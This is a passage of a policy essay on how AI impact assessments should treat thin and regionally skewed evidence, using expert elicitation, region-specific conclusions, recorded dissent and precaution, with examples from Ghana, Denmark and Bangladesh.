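Where there are hardly any studies, assessors can ask people who know the subject for their best estimates. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to do this, because the first or most senior speaker often sets the range for everyone else. Structured expert elicitation reduces that influence. There are several versions, but most follow similar steps:

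1. **Choosing experts.** The organisers write a question with a definite answer, such as "Of 100 Ghanaian clinics that start using an AI consultation tool in January 2027, how many will still use it at the end of 2028?" They then look for ten or so people with different kinds of knowledge. Nurses' supervisors and officials who buy equipment may know more about this than AI researchers.
2. **Private estimates.** Each expert writes down a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best guess, without seeing the others' answers.
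3. **Discussion.** A facilitator shows all the answers without names, and the experts explain what they know. They don't have to agree.
4. **Revision.** Each expert privately gives a second set of figures.
5. **Scoring.** The experts also answer questions to which the organisers already know the answer, and the organisers check how often the truth lies within each expert's range.

In an invented example, five experts first give best guesses of 20, 30, 35, 60 and 80 clinics, an average of 45. During the discussion, a supervisor explains that the licences run out when a donor's grant ends. Their new guesses are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60, an average of 35. The range is still wide, and the organisers should report it along with the average.

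Scoring experts matters because they are often too sure of themselves. If someone's ranges should contain the truth eight times out of ten but do so only four times, the organisers can give that person's answers less weight. They also have to consider how wide the ranges are, since a range of 0 to 100 clinics is useless even if it always contains the true number. The test questions need to be about the region, because a good record on American hospitals is weak evidence of good judgement about Ghanaian ones.

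Both AI assessments already draw on similar exercises. Bengio and colleagues include capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. The UN Panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters estimated AI's contribution to productivity growth. Their median estimate was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. These figures are for the United States, and the Panel gives no equivalent for any developing country.

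Expert elicitation is harder when few experts know the region. Organisers may fill the remaining places on the panel with outsiders, who will probably reason from the countries they know. If eight outsiders each guess that 60 clinics will keep the tool and two Ghanaians each guess 20, the average is 52. The result then has the same regional skew as the published research, but a respected method makes it look more credible. The two Ghanaians may also have worked on the same project, in which case their agreement is worth little more than one opinion.

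It helps to have outsiders estimate how fast an AI tool will improve and what it will cost, and local experts estimate how many clinics could pay for it. Organisers can publish local and outside answers separately, hold the discussion in a language that local experts use at work, and pay people whose employers won't give them the time. If they can find only two or three people who know the subject, they should report each view with its reasons, without averaging them.

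Expert estimates are still judgements, and an assessment has to label them as such. The UN Panel's mandate may not let it collect these estimates itself, but a university could do so and publish the results for the Panel to cite.

### Rules for writing conclusions

An assessment should first name the places studied. Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. The study took place at four endoscopy centres in Poland, where the detection rate for a type of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. Writing "endoscopists at four Polish centres" instead of "clinicians" takes little more space and lets a hospital director in Lagos see where the finding comes from.

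A general caution at the front of a report is a weak substitute for one beside the relevant finding. Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that risks may differ between countries and regions because of differences in AI use, infrastructure and institutions, but someone who opens the report at the page on tumours won't see that caution.

The second rule is to repeat the analysis without each region in turn. Suppose that 40 studies find an average gain of 12.2% from an AI tool (again, the numbers are invented):

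| Region left out | Number of studies | Average gain in that region | Average gain in the remaining studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20 | 14% | 10.4% |
| Europe | 12 | 12% | 12.3% |
| East Asia | 6 | 10% | 12.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 2% | 12.7% |

The result in the last column never moves by more than two points, but this doesn't show that it is stable. Leaving out Africa changes it so little only because there are just two African studies. Comparing the last two columns is more useful. The other regions predict Europe's result almost exactly, but for sub-Saharan Africa they predict 12.7%, while the studies found 2%. With only two studies, that difference could be due to chance, but it is reason enough not to call the average global.

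The third rule is to keep the chapters' regional limits in the executive summary. In its chapter on the economy, the UN Panel writes that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, this becomes "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The summary omits the country, replaces "roughly" with "over", and changes the starting year. A minister in Kampala could reasonably think the figure describes jobs worldwide and find it reassuring, though the American data don't justify that. An editor could prevent this by comparing every number in the summary with the chapter it comes from.

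The last rule is to record dissent. The Panel describes its task as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but in its disclaimer it says only that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points some members doubt. According to UN Transcripts, Maria Ressa told governments in June that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", so presumably some members had stronger concerns that the report leaves out. A sentence such as "Three members consider the Kenyan trial sufficient evidence for similar urban clinics; the others would wait for a second trial" would show readers the disagreement and its cause without naming anyone.

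### The labour-market finding, rewritten

The UN Panel's comparison of young American workers with Danish chatbot users shows how these rules would change a finding. The Panel could have written:

In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to their peers by July 2025 (medium confidence). The figure comes from payroll records, mainly of larger employers, and does not show how much of the fall AI caused (low confidence). In Denmark, a study of 11 occupations up to the end of 2024 found almost no difference in earnings or hours between workers who used chatbots and similar workers who did not (medium confidence). The studies used different methods, so they cannot show whether institutions explain the difference in results. This report cites no study that measures AI's effect on employment in a developing country.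 Estimates for Latin America show which jobs contain tasks that AI could do, but not what has happened to those jobs, and the effects on informal workers are unknown.

Other assessors might choose different confidence levels, but they would have to explain why. The Panel could strengthen the first finding with research from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite a British study in which hiring slowed at firms highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, particularly for junior posts. The statement about developing countries is deliberately modest because the Panel could claim that no study exists only after a documented search.

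The executive summary mentions neither the American nor the Danish result. It could include a shorter version:

> Job prospects have worsened for young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Danish workers who used chatbots saw little change in pay or hours up to the end of 2024. Either result may not hold in developing countries, where AI's effects on jobs remain largely unmeasured.

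The Safety Report has a similar problem. Its summary says that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment", but the report names the countries studied, Denmark and the United States, only in the chapter. "Studies in Denmark and the United States have found no effect on overall employment so far" would have been more accurate and no longer than the original sentence.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

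The UN Panel's "evidence dilemma" is mainly about the danger of waiting too long to act. Bengio and colleagues use the same term, but add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Acting too early may be the greater danger for a poor country. A ministry with three lawyers cannot easily replace a bad AI law two years later, and money for an ineffective programme has to be taken from other uses.

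Supporters of precaution argue that governments should not need proof before they guard against a serious harm. Bengio said in a statement released by the United Nations that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But science can't guarantee this for most technologies. By the rule of three, even a million deployments without a failure can't rule out a small failure rate. A government's decision should therefore also depend on how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what protection would cost. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, similarly concerns serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures.

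A government can act on weak evidence. Suppose that keeping a manual backup for an AI tool costs a clinic $1,000 a year, and that a failure without the backup would cost $20,000. The backup is worth its price if the yearly chance of failure is above 5%. If thirty clinics used the tool for a year without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, so their record doesn't justify dropping the backup. But the rate could also be 1%, in which case the backup wouldn't be worth its price. A government that can't find out the rate soon might keep the backup for another year and have someone record the failures.

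Health panels openly make decisions on thin evidence. Under the GRADE system, they rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, so they can strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if patients would otherwise probably die. The UN Panel doesn't make recommendations, but it could help governments make their own by telling them how severe and reversible a harm would be and how long it would take to get better evidence.

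The Panel has already reached one precautionary conclusion from thin evidence. After describing dangerous medical mistranslations in Tigrinya and a review of language technology for African healthcare, it writes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless people have adapted and tested them for the languages and cultures concerned. This conclusion goes well beyond the languages in the translation study, but it is reasonable because a wrong dose can kill and a test with native speakers is cheap. However, a complete ban on translation tools could also harm patients in clinics without an interpreter.

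Sometimes governments can avoid the dilemma by choosing a measure that makes sense however the evidence turns out. According to Xinhua, the Panel says in its November brief that the economy-wide productivity gains from the most advanced models "remain uncertain", and that countries can meanwhile build narrower systems for particular tasks. A crop-disease tool can be useful in Malawi whether or not those models raise global growth. The Panel also says that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" this way, but that claim needs its own evidence, because narrow systems can also fail, as they did for families in Telangana.

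Confidence labels could also draw attention away from developing countries. If most findings about Africa are labelled "low confidence", governments and donors may give Africa less attention. There seems to be no direct test of this, but it could happen in several ways. Authors with little space tend to keep their most certain findings, and the IPCC advises its authors to present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern. Readers may also take "low confidence that AI has eliminated jobs in Bangladesh" to mean that jobs in Bangladesh are safe. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that readers in 24 countries misread the IPCC's probability terms, tending to interpret them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers did better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

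Dropping the confidence labels would make weak findings look as solid as strong ones. It would be better to keep the labels and add the reason for the low confidence and what is at stake. For Bangladesh, an assessor could write: "No study cited here has measured AI's effect on jobs in Bangladesh. Many people there work in garments and outsourced services, which AI could affect. A labour force survey with questions on AI would begin to fill the gap." A labour minister or a donor could act on that. A donor who ranked countries by how many people a wrong guess could hurt would put Bangladesh, with its tens of millions of workers, near the top. Ranking them by the confidence of existing findings would keep sending money to the places that already have the most research.
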